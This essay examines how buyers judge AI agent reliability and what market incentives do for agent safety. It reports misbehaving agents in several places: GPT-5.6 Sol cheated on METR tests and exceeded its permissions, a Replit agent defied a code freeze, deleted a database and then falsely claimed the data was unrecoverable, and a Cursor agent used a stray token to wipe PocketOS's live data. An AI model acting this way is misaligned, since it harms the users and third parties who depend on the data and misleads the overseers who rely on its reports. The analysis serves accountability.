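OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, is a good example of what buyers see. Its opening claims include scores of 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, each given as a single percentage.

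Scores this high limit how inconsistent a model can be. If a model averages 98% over single attempts, its pass^8 on the same tasks must be at least 85%, and it is that low only when failures are spread evenly across the tasks. But this holds only if the score counts every attempt. If a laboratory kept the best of five attempts, a model that succeeded just 54% of the time on each task could also score 98%. A buyer therefore needs to know how many attempts the model had at each task before drawing any conclusion from its score.

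The benchmark closest to an office agent's work has a lower score. OpenAI, which calls Astra "the world's best computer use model", reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. If that is an average over single attempts, pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, could be from 8% to 73%. At 8%, a company that gave the agent the same job on eight days would almost always see it fail at least once. At 73%, the agent would fail the same jobs every time, so the company could work out which ones to keep for its staff.

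A model's ranking also depends on the choice of benchmark. OpenAI describes Astra as state of the art in software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* combines several benchmarks into one index for Epoch and scores Astra at 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Both can be right, since a model can lead on one benchmark and trail on the average of many.

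Laboratories and vendors also choose the scaffold. The announcement quotes the maker of Devin, a coding agent, as saying that Astra performs best on the company's internal benchmark when it runs inside Devin's software. Outsiders can't check an internal benchmark, and a buyer who puts Astra in other software may get different results. Choosing a scaffold that suits the model isn't necessarily misleading. METR also does this, using a separate set of practice tasks, because a poor scaffold can make a capable model look incapable. The score is useful to a buyer if the product comes with the same scaffold.

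Flawed tasks can make scores too high or too low. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks from τ-bench, accuracy and calibration improved for the models they compared. Calibration improved because a wrong answer key makes a correct, confident agent look overconfident. Consistency didn't reliably improve, so bad answer keys can't explain why it was low. If all 24 faulty tasks marked right answers as wrong, a perfect agent would have scored only 52% on the full set.

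Models can also exploit a benchmark's faults. In an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model extracted hidden code describing a task's expected answer and inserted programs that revealed secret tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts. A buyer who saw only the higher figure would count some of the cheating as completed work.

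OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff approved that unflattering report before publication, and the company deserves credit for allowing it. In its Astra announcement, OpenAI also describes giving models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while OpenAI reports 0% for Astra. The 0% is more reassuring to a buyer if it comes from many trials.

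The technical report Anthropic released with Claude Opus 5.5 includes an outside assessment by METR (2026). METR had ten business days to test the model on five tasks, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. The assessment addressed a question about capability, whether the model could speed up AI research. OpenAI's figures on its own research, and similar ones from Google, are more useful for judging reliability because they include ordinary jobs that the agents failed.

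Vendors that build agents on these models more often publish results from live use, such as Fin's average of 67% of cases resolved. Those figures come from real customers, but they are averages too. Part of the problem is that vendors have no standard reliability figure to publish. In a Princeton University comment to NIST, the US standards agency, the researchers behind the reliability study wrote that benchmark evaluations focus almost exclusively on accuracy. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, adds that the industry lacks good tools for measuring reliability.

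### Whether better models become reliable on their own

The strongest argument for waiting is partly arithmetic, because an agent has less room to be inconsistent as its average success rate approaches 100%.

| Average success rate | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 2% | 60% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 43% | 90% |
| 95% | 0.81 | 66% | 95% |
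| 99% | 0.96 | 92% | 99% |

Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is true of an agent that never makes mistakes, but reply that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve, so agents will probably stay well short of perfect scores for the foreseeable future.

Their reply is convincing for work at the limit of what models can do, but less so for a buyer whose work stays the same. An airline's refund policy doesn't get harder as models improve. If a new model handles 99% of that airline's requests correctly, it will also be consistent on them, even if it is erratic on a new benchmark. Vendors who advertise agents that can take on whole jobs are usually selling them for work nearer the limit, where the gap between the lowest and highest pass^8 is widest.

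High accuracy doesn't guarantee the other parts of reliability. An accurate agent may still fail when a request is reworded, or do serious damage in the few cases it gets wrong.

Calibration and obedience to rules have improved along with capability, but this doesn't show that capability caused the improvement. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that laboratories trained for both deliberately, though they can't confirm it because the companies keep their training methods private. If they are right, the gains came from separate work on reliability. The simplest version of the multitask argument predicts that vendors will neglect whatever buyers can't easily measure. Deliberate training for these two properties would be evidence against it, since few buyers could have measured either one.

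Consistency on difficult tasks and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones are the parts of reliability that most clearly need dedicated work. Some of that work can happen outside the model. A vendor can run an agent several times and send the case to a person when the answers disagree, or move a fixed procedure into ordinary software, as Salesforce did. Repeated runs cost more, and fixed rules narrow what the agent can decide alone, so a vendor that does either has a more expensive or less autonomous agent to advertise.

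## How organisations choose, test and contract for agents

Vendors have more reason to make agents reliable if customers will pay extra for reliability. Companies that buy agents often say that reliability matters to them, but better evidence comes from what they check before signing, what they write into the contract, and what they do after an agent fails.

### Who starts a purchase

Executives are very enthusiastic about agents, but they seldom have to check an agent's work themselves. Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group told CIO Dive that he had spoken to 350 boards and executive teams in two years, and that all of them were "very excited about agents". Companies that talk to consultants about AI are probably keener than most. Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, complains that many workplaces brief executives first and train frontline staff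 last.

The reason for buying an agent affects how the company later judges it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the 86 whose systems were live or in a pilot. Of those who gave their reasons, 80% wanted higher productivity and 72% wanted to save hours of human work, but only 12% wanted to reduce risk. A team can measure saved time within weeks, whereas a reduction in risk takes much longer to show. The first report to management is therefore likely to include the hours an agent saved but not the complaints it causes months later.

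### Demonstrations and security questionnaires

The buyer next sees a demonstration, which shows little about how often the agent fails. Vendors can also supply reliability figures, but Tim Sanders of the software-review company G2 told CIO Dive that these are hard to rely on because products that work in the lab face messier conditions outside it. The analysts CIO Dive interviewed advised buyers to ask about security and access controls, changes to the user interface, and whether the agent works with other agents, all of which a vendor could answer without disclosing a failure rate.

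Large organisations usually also send a security questionnaire, which asks where the vendor stores data, who can read it and how the vendor protects it. The answers help the buyer assess the risk of theft, but are less useful for assessing the risk that an agent allowed to read customer records will show one customer's details to another. In Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), a survey of 2,527 decision-makers, exposure of personal data was the most common reason for withdrawing a live customer-service agent. It was the main cause at 31% of organisations, compared with 22% for made-up answers.

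A buyer who asks for a failure rate may find that the vendor doesn't have one. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Nineteen left testing to developers as a side task, and seven had no explicit criteria for judging their product. Seventeen had little confidence that they could tell whether a new model improved their product. The sample is small, but it suggests that some vendors publish no results because they never measured any.

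### What a pilot measures

In a pilot, a company tries the agent on its own work, usually with few users and close supervision. This is the buyer's best chance to measure reliability before committing, but many teams don't collect the data they would need. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with live or pilot systems and found that 15 had no benchmark for their agent. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and comparing two versions of the agent in use. In the wider survey, only 39% had compared their agent with the software or staff it was meant to replace.

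The interviewed teams had practical reasons for this. Some spent months collecting and labelling cases because no public data existed for their field. A team whose agent prepares insurance approvals learns about some mistakes only when a claim loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. Most teams therefore have people judge the agent's output (74% of those who answered the survey's question on evaluation). A reviewer can catch a bad answer, but the company learns the failure rate only if someone counts the corrections.

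When companies report that a pilot succeeded, they often mean that it saved time or money. Sweeney describes an eye-care practice that used AI for clinical notes and patient intake. Within 60 days, administrative overhead fell by 35% and clinical staff got back more than ten hours a week. These are real benefits, but Sweeney gives no figure for errors in the notes, and a clinic could save as many hours even if its notes got slightly worse.

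*READY or Not* (2026) proposes a more useful test. The buyer sets a reliability target for the agent and its human reviewers together, finds the least review needed to reach it, and confirms the result on fresh cases. Two agents had almost the same success rate alone, around 72.5%. To reach 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one agent's cases and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases.

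Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest that a company set minimum scores for consistency and predictability that a customer-service agent must reach before it leaves its pilot. They warn that developers could tune an agent to these scores without fixing the underlying failures, and that a company might use a good score to justify launching too early.

### What the contract promises

Vendors of business software commonly promise a level of uptime, the share of time that a service is available, in their contracts. An uptime of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A vendor could keep that promise with an agent that answers every question wrongly, because uptime measures only whether the service responds. If the vendor misses the target, the customer usually gets a credit against a later bill.

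A promise of accuracy is much harder to write because the buyer and vendor have to agree on what counts as a failure. Many software vendors instead disclaim any guarantee of correct output and cap their liability for damages, often at about a year's fees. Suppose an agent costs $50,000 a year and sends out $400,000 in wrong refunds. With that cap, the buyer could recover at most $50,000, and perhaps nothing if the disclaimer covers the error.

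The contract also has to settle who is responsible for the agent's actions. If it treats every action taken with the customer's password as the customer's own, the customer is responsible for a wrong payment even when the model caused it. Vendors can reasonably argue that the customer chose the agent's permissions and wrote its instructions. Sweeney advises buyers to settle accountability before signing, record how well the work was done before they introduced the agent, and put measures of success in writing. She also wants vendors to tie part of their payment to agreed results. This is an adviser's opinion and doesn't show how many buyers get such terms, though she would have less reason to recommend them if they were standard.

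Many buyers couldn't enforce a promise of accuracy even if their contract included one. VentureBeat research republished in *Wall Street is debating the AI buildout. Enterprises just answered* found that only 23% of enterprises check the quality of live agents' answers in real time. Another 51% monitor only system health, such as uptime. Those buyers would have records to prove that an agent had been offline, but might not be able to prove that it had misquoted a refund policy.

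A short contract can partly replace a promise of quality, because a dissatisfied customer can leave. SaaStr argues that agent contracts effectively last one year, since customers can take their written instructions to another vendor. In *The AI churn wave*, Poyar mentions contracts that let customers leave after three months and says, without giving a source, that 70–80% of customers do. When one leaves, the vendor loses nine months of fees, usually a far larger penalty than a service credit.

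This protects buyers only against problems that appear early. In the earlier example, an agent deletes a database once in every 2,000 jobs, and a customer gives it 200 jobs a year. The customer has only about a 2.5% chance of seeing a deletion in the first three months, so it would almost certainly keep the agent.

### What US government buyers require

US federal agencies have stricter rules than most private buyers set themselves. In April 2025, the White House budget office, OMB, issued one memo on using AI and another, M-25-22, on buying it. M-25-22 applies to requests for bids issued after 1 October 2025, except for national security purchases. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* lists performance validation and testing before award among the subjects contracts must cover.

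According to Federal Budget IQ, the memo directs agencies towards contracts in which vendors give them the "access and time necessary" for an independent evaluation and disclose how they test the product and what they found. Private buyers often lack this evidence. The memo also recommends plans for monitoring quality and payments tied to the results, as JD Supra explains. Contracts must let agencies monitor performance regularly, but National Law Review notes that the memo only encourages agencies to make vendors carry out their own regular assessments.

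The memo on using AI adds requirements for "high-impact" systems. Covington (2025) describes these as systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. An agent that decides benefit claims would probably qualify, while one that resets employees' passwords probably wouldn't. Agencies must test high-impact systems before deployment, assess their effects and monitor them afterwards, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements but must publish the waiver.

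Covington also points out that the policies target software that agencies use mainly for its AI, not software that merely includes some. This could leave a large gap, because vendors often add agents to products customers already own. An agency that bought a personnel system years ago might receive an agent in an update without a new competition for the contract.

For covered purchases, the rules give vendors a reason to test their agents. A vendor that has paid for tests to win a federal contract can show other customers the results at little extra cost. But the results go to the federal agency, so a private buyer still has to ask for them.

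### Failures after launch

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed 140 respondents in its August 2026 survey. Among organisations that test before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass their tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

The July and August surveys may have found the same failure rate. The July figure, 49% of 108 enterprises according to Renascence, appears to cover all respondents, while the August figure of 61% covers only those that test their agents. If four in five of August's respondents tested their agents, 61% of them would be about 49% of the whole group.

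In a larger survey, Harris Poll questioned 685 chief information officers in eight countries for Dataiku, which sells AI software. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) reports that 31% had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers. In the UK, 53% had. The UK figure may be higher because British companies control their agents badly, use more of them or notice more of their failures.

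In Sinch's survey, 74% of organisations with live customer agents had shut one down or rolled it back. The figure was higher, at 81%, among those that described their safeguards as fully mature, possibly because, as Sinch suggests, companies with better monitoring see failures that others miss. Technical leaders also reported more rollbacks than business leaders (77% against 69%), so the executives who approve the next purchase may not fully know how the last one went.

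VentureBeat's August survey seems to show buyers responding to such failures. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% already allowed certain changes to live systems after automated tests alone, or were building towards this within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

Plumb gives good reasons to be cautious about the change. The surveys drew on separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members, and August's group included more people with the final say over AI purchases. That difference can't explain the whole fall, because the share also dropped from 88% to 61% among those decision-makers. Still, the August result comes from only about 118 organisations that deploy agents.

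The results also change faster than company policy usually does. Machine Learning Times, which republished VentureBeat's June findings, reports that two-thirds of organisations allowed or were building towards unreviewed changes. Taken at face value, that share rose by about eight points in one month and fell by 19 in the next, to 56% in August. The June figure may include organisations without agents, in which case the comparable August figure is 47%. With either figure, a few months of data from changing groups can't establish a trend.

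TheNote's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that, in the July survey, companies that had relied on a misleading test were the most likely to remove human review. This is evidence against the idea that failure makes buyers careful. These companies may have learned nothing from the failure, or companies that use agents heavily may have both more failures and more to gain from automating the checks. A survey would have to follow the same companies before and after a failure to tell which explanation is right.

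### Cancellations and renewals

Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. The forecast has more than a year left to run, but news articles often repeat the number as if the cancellations had already happened. The same release includes a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, which covered how much their organisations had invested but not whether they had cancelled anything.

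Surveys of actual cancellations give very different results. *AI Rollback* (2026), a story by the news agency ANI, reports that 18% of organisations had abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives after quality failures and adoption problems. Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, reports that more than half had abandoned projects because of unclear goals.

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
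|---|---|---|
| *AI Rollback* | 18% | Organisations that have abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives |
| Hale | Over half | Firms that have abandoned AI projects over unclear goals |
| Sinch | 74% | Organisations that have shut down or rolled back a live customer agent |
| Gartner | Over 40% | Agentic projects that Gartner expects companies to cancel by the end of 2027 |

The first three figures count companies, while Gartner's counts projects. If a company starts ten projects and each has a 10% chance of cancellation, it has a 65% chance of cancelling at least one. A survey could therefore find that most companies had abandoned a project even though 90% of projects survived. A rollback may also be temporary. Sinch describes support queues that clear once the agent comes back online.

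Revenue records are better evidence than recollections. Poyar examined 2025 subscription data from about 200 companies whose main product is AI. Their median gross revenue retention, which is the share of existing customers' yearly payments that a company keeps, excluding any extra purchases, was just 40%, up from 27% in January. Retention was 70% for products that cost more than $250 a month, about the same as for other business software, but 23% for those under $50.

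These figures suggest that businesses making a serious purchase don't abandon AI products unusually often. The figures cover many products that aren't agents, and Poyar thinks people who buy the cheap products often treat the subscription as a trial. Ramp (2026), which handles companies' card payments, found that about 4% of business customers cancel OpenAI each month, and almost the same share cancel Anthropic. If that rate held for every customer, about 39% would leave within a year. None of this data links cancellations to how often the product failed, so it can't show whether unreliable vendors lose more business.

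Sinch comes closer to testing this link. It found that 91% of enterprises that had rolled back an agent had evaluated or were evaluating a new communications provider. This is weak evidence that customers punish failure, because 86% of all the enterprises surveyed had talked to alternative providers in the past year. These providers also carry messages and calls, and may not have supplied the agent that failed. Sinch is one of them, so it benefits if customers blame their present provider.

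Gartner's *Ditch the Full Autonomy Fantasy Before It Kills Your AI Agent Renewals* (2026) warns vendors that buyers have started comparing the cost of human oversight with the job cuts they expected. If a company planned to save ten salaries but needs four people to check the agent, it saves only six, before paying for the agent. Such comparisons would penalise vendors for exaggerating autonomy, as defenders of the market predict. But Gartner's remedy includes "metrics that redefine ROI in your favor", which a vendor could adopt without making its agent more dependable.

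### Who gets paid for reliability

Some companies have changed how they use agents. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) describes how Adobe, Salesforce, the mining company Freeport-McMoRan and the IT-services company Kyndryl learned to run fewer, better-targeted agents and to measure their results more rigorously. Fortune chose these companies because they already used agents extensively, so they may have learned more than most.

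Pan and colleagues provide broader evidence that builders give up autonomy to get reliability. In 68% of the systems they studied, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 16 set the order of work in advance, and several let the agent only read data or suggest actions. The researchers recruited largely through their own networks and looked only at systems that had reached a pilot or launch, so they probably missed careless projects that failed early. Their data ends in November 2025, before much stronger models arrived.

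Stevens (2026) reports in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that Sunday's share of business AI use, measured from payment data, fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. If agents worked evenly across the week, Sunday's share would be about 14%. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. The data only partly supports this, because an invoice agent running without supervision would also have little to do on a Sunday, when few suppliers send bills.

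Buyers may regard this caution as temporary. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of the leaders surveyed expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. A company can expect this and still agree, as 75% did, that people and agents working together create more value than automation alone. Waiting is sensible if better agents are coming. Cost may also explain some of the restraint. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026) reports that Uber used up its whole 2026 AI budget in four months. Spending at that rate would make a company cautious about new agents even if they never made a mistake.

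When Sinch asked what matters in choosing a communications provider, 29% put reliability first, and price came eighth out of nine factors. Buyers also spend heavily on reliability, but much of the money goes to their own staff. Sinch found that 84% of the engineering teams working on customer agents spend at least half their time on safeguards. In VentureBeat's August survey, 30% of respondents expected human review to be their fastest-growing reliability expense, more than chose any other and almost unchanged from 31% in July. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions.

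This spending shows that buyers value reliability, but it doesn't reward vendors for making reliable agents. A vendor benefits only if buyers can see that its agent needs less checking. In the *READY or Not* comparison, the better agent saved 96 reviews per 1,000 cases. If each review costs $10, a buyer could pay up to 96 cents more per case for that agent without losing money. A buyer whose pilot recorded only success rates would see two nearly equal agents and have no reason to pay more for the better one.

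## What these incentives do to the safety of agents

A buyer who knows exactly how often an agent fails may still pay too little for safety, because much of the harm can fall on other people. Economists call such a cost an externality. Suppose an agent fails badly on one task in 10,000, and each bad failure costs third parties $50,000 and the buyer $2,000. A safeguard that costs $1 per task and halves the risk would save third parties an average of $2.50 per task and the buyer $0.10. The total savings exceed the cost, but the buyer declines because it would spend $1 to save $0.10.

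The vendor has no reason to add the safeguard unless customers ask for it, because they would pay $1 more per task for something worth ten cents to them. The third parties would gladly pay for it, but they don't know they are the ones affected until the agent harms them. Over a million tasks, the buyer comes out $900,000 ahead by declining the safeguard, while third parties lose an extra $2.5 million.

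The conflict between the buyer's interest and everyone else's depends on how rare the failures are.

| Chance of a bad failure | Third parties save, per task | Buyer saves, per task | What the buyer does about the $1 safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $250 | $10 | Pays for it |
| 1 in 1,000 | $25 | $1 | Breaks even |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2.50 | $0.10 | Declines, though it is worthwhile overall |
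| 1 in 100,000 | $0.25 | $0.01 | Declines, and it isn't worthwhile overall |

With these costs, buyers skip a worthwhile safeguard when the failure rate is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 26,000. A more reliable agent can therefore lead its buyer to drop a safeguard. If the failure rate fell from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000, the buyer would stop paying for the safeguard. Third parties' average loss would still fall from $50 to $10 per task, but it would have fallen to $5 if the buyer had kept the safeguard.

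The buyer's share of the harm can also increase, because customers harmed by a failure may leave and a court may order compensation. In the original example, the buyer would pay for the safeguard if it had to bear at least $18,000 of the $50,000 harm to third parties.

Agents that browse the web are a real, though milder, example of an externality. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents in their index present themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. Browser Use markets its agent's ability to get past systems that block bots and to browse "like a human". The buyer gets the job done, while the website's owner serves the traffic and can't tell the agent from a person. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, replies that an assistant fetching a page for its user is doing what a human assistant would do. Whoever is right, Browser Use is openly advertising a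 feature that burdens outsiders, so buyers haven't overlooked a hidden defect.

### Permissions and approvals

An agent's permissions limit how much damage it can do. Broad permissions also make an agent easier to sell, since a new customer can watch it work without first deciding which files and accounts it may touch. This commercial motive is an inference, because Staufer and colleagues document only the products, which vary. Coding agents tended to ask before editing files or running commands, while browser agents asked only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. Five of the 30 agents gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had begun. Sales pressure does not always produce loose defaults, however, since HubSpot's agents ask for approval by default, although customers can let them run without it in the background.

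Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the best-documented case of a vendor removing approval steps. It used to ask for approval before every file change and command. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described this default as safe but said it prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. Some users had turned off the checks. In auto mode, a classifier, which is a program that examines each action, blocks those that look harmful. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its paid plans.

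Anthropic is explicit about the commercial benefit. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that business customers who adopted the mode submit about 25% more code changes, though some of that gap may exist because busier teams adopted it first. Anthropic also reports that users approved 97% of the old approval requests. Most of those requests were probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that people had stopped reading them.

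Hyrax's *Claude Code auto mode default August 14* reports a direct test in which human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and a classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers let 910 dangerous commands through and the classifier let through 116. An agent in auto mode would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands before replacing human approval with the classifier did more harm than good. Keeping both checks would add little, because if people caught 13.6% of what the classifier missed, they would stop about 16 more commands. These are the vendor's results for its own product, and a different mix of commands could produce a smaller gap. But they are strong evidence that removing an approval step can make an agent safer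 if a better check replaces it.

Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but approve almost every individual command. A vendor could therefore stop asking for approval of most commands and still ask for approval of the plan. The risk is that a vendor will stop asking about commands without building a good classifier. Its customers would get the same gain in speed as they would with one, and a demonstration would not reveal the difference.

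### Testing the model but not the agent

A vendor that builds on another company's model can cite the developer's safety tests for free, but those tests may not cover what the vendor added. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer, who led the AI Agent Index, says that behaviour critical to safety comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model. A model that refuses to delete a customer's records during a test chat might still delete them by mistake once a vendor connects it to a live database.

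The index is the broadest survey of what vendors disclose about agent safety. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each of 30 agents, including who makes the agent, how a user can stop it and who has tested it. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did no testing of their own. The results describe the market on 31 December 2025.

Of the 13 agents that the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* describes as having frontier levels of autonomy, only four disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models. Across the whole index, 25 of the 30 agents had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no information about outside testing.

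The index has eight safety fields for each of its 30 agents, and 135 of those 240 fields were empty. The gaps were largest for the enterprise agents that companies build and run on a vendor's platform.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 13 | 66% |
| Browser | 5 | 60% |
| Chat | 12 | 44% |

A vendor with an empty entry may still have done the work. The researchers wrote "None found" when they could find no public information, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something didn't exist. HubSpot, for example, hired a security company to try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results. A vendor may also share its tests only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, or keep them private so that attackers can't learn from them. The researchers gave every company four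 weeks to correct its entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. The others may have had nothing to add, or may not have thought a reply was worth the time.

Staufer calls the pattern a weaker form of "safety washing", because vendors say much more about what their agents can do than about their risks. The index supports this for product features, but less well for test results, since vendors published capability benchmark scores for only nine of the 30 agents and internal safety results for five. For most agents they published neither, which looks more like a general reluctance to publish measurements than a habit of hiding bad ones.

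The index also can't show that sales incentives caused the gaps. Testing a finished agent is hard when each customer connects it to different tools, even for a vendor with the best intentions. Disclosure doesn't guarantee a safe product either. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, yet a Claude Code agent deleted the production data of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider, as TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports.

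### Early release and misplaced trust

Competition may also push vendors to release agents before their safeguards work. Cursor, a popular coding tool, advertises a Plan Mode that is meant to limit its agent to reading files until the user approves a plan. In December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a "critical bug" in how the mode enforced this, after an agent had deleted files despite an instruction to stop. The bug doesn't prove that Cursor released the mode too early, because careful companies also ship bugs. Proving that would take internal records, such as ones showing that managers overruled a failed test to keep a launch date.

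Users can add to the danger by believing the advertising. Replit, whose agent builds software, billed itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" in 2025, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it, often without reading the code. Customers who can't read code have little besides the vendor's claims to help them judge whether the agent is safe.

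Usage data suggests that users' trust in agents depends more on experience than on advertising. In early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default, Anthropic found that new users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose steadily as they gained experience (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*). If advertising had created most of the trust, new users would have let the agent act freely from the start. The study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), attributes the rise partly to growing trust and partly to users discovering a setting that suited them better. It covers programmers, who can judge an agent's work better than most users.

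Anthropic concluded that users give its models less freedom than the models can handle. As support, it cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person almost five hours, with a 50% success rate. Success at that rate shows little about what the model could safely do unwatched. An experienced user's trust has a similar weakness. Someone who has run 750 sessions without trouble has good evidence about common mistakes, but may well never have seen a failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions.

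### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the investor behind SaaStr, spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app with Replit's agent. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* gives the company's own account. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which bars any changes to the software, and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes. When some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. It then falsely told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that he recovered it manually.

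The agent could reach those records because Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and live use. Software companies normally keep the two separate so that a mistake in testing can't affect real customers. SaaStr admits it never thought to check whether Replit did. Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases, easier recovery and a planning-only mode for the agent. Masad also offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025).

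The immediate cause was an ordinary engineering fault combined with an unreliable agent. Commercial pressure could plausibly explain why the fault was still there. A single database is simpler for beginners, whom Replit wanted to attract, and a second one adds nothing to a demonstration. Replit was able to announce a fix within days, so the fix had probably been a low priority rather than difficult. However, a company that had failed to foresee the problem would also have fixed it quickly. SaaStr partly blames overselling, which it says leads to "dangerous overreliance".

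Hardly anyone outside SaaStr suffered. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* questions whether "production" was the right word for what looked like a quickly built test project. SaaStr, the buyer, bore most of the loss and could complain loudly about it, so this case fits the information explanation better than the externality argument.

### PocketOS and the car rental firms

A failure in April 2026 spread further. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Crane, describes how a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a login problem during a routine job in a test environment. The agent tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It had found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated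 file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. The agent deleted the live database in nine seconds, and the backups stored with it were lost too.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were still being charged for accounts that no longer existed.

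*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab, gives Railway's account. Users who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older route, built for automated scripts, that deleted data immediately. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted to particular jobs. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens, but concedes that "the path of least resistance" produced one with more access than the work required. Railway recovered the lost data from copies it kept elsewhere and extended the 48-hour delay to every route.

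Crane blames an industry that markets safety faster than it builds it. The evidence for this is mixed. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that Railway had been encouraging customers to use coding agents. Railway had also promoted a new connection for agents the day before. But the agent didn't use that connection, which Abdelwahab says offers only a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. It used an older route built for scripts that did exactly what their programmers wrote, so the defect was an ordinary engineering fault. Commercial pressure better explains why Railway encouraged customers to use agents before closing that route.

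Cursor's part is harder to judge. Its agent violated written instructions not to run destructive commands unasked. Crane treats the agent's later "confession" as proof of which rules it broke, but the confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with what caused its behaviour. Replit's agent had been just as definite when it falsely claimed that the data could not be recovered. Crane also had reason to stress the vendors' failings, having stored the token and relied on backups kept beside the original data.

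This case fits the externality argument much better than Replit's does. The rental firms and their customers hadn't chosen Cursor or Railway and couldn't have inspected either. Even so, PocketOS bore a good part of the harm, through a day of emergency work and the risk of losing clients who had stayed for five years. Those clients could punish PocketOS by leaving, but a driver stranded at a rental desk couldn't put that pressure on PocketOS, let alone on Cursor.

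Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did harm without an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished television season. Neither source shows how common such failures are, because a count of failures means little without the number of tasks that agents completed safely. Cyera also has a commercial interest in its count, since it sells protection against such damage.

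### Where the market pushes towards safety

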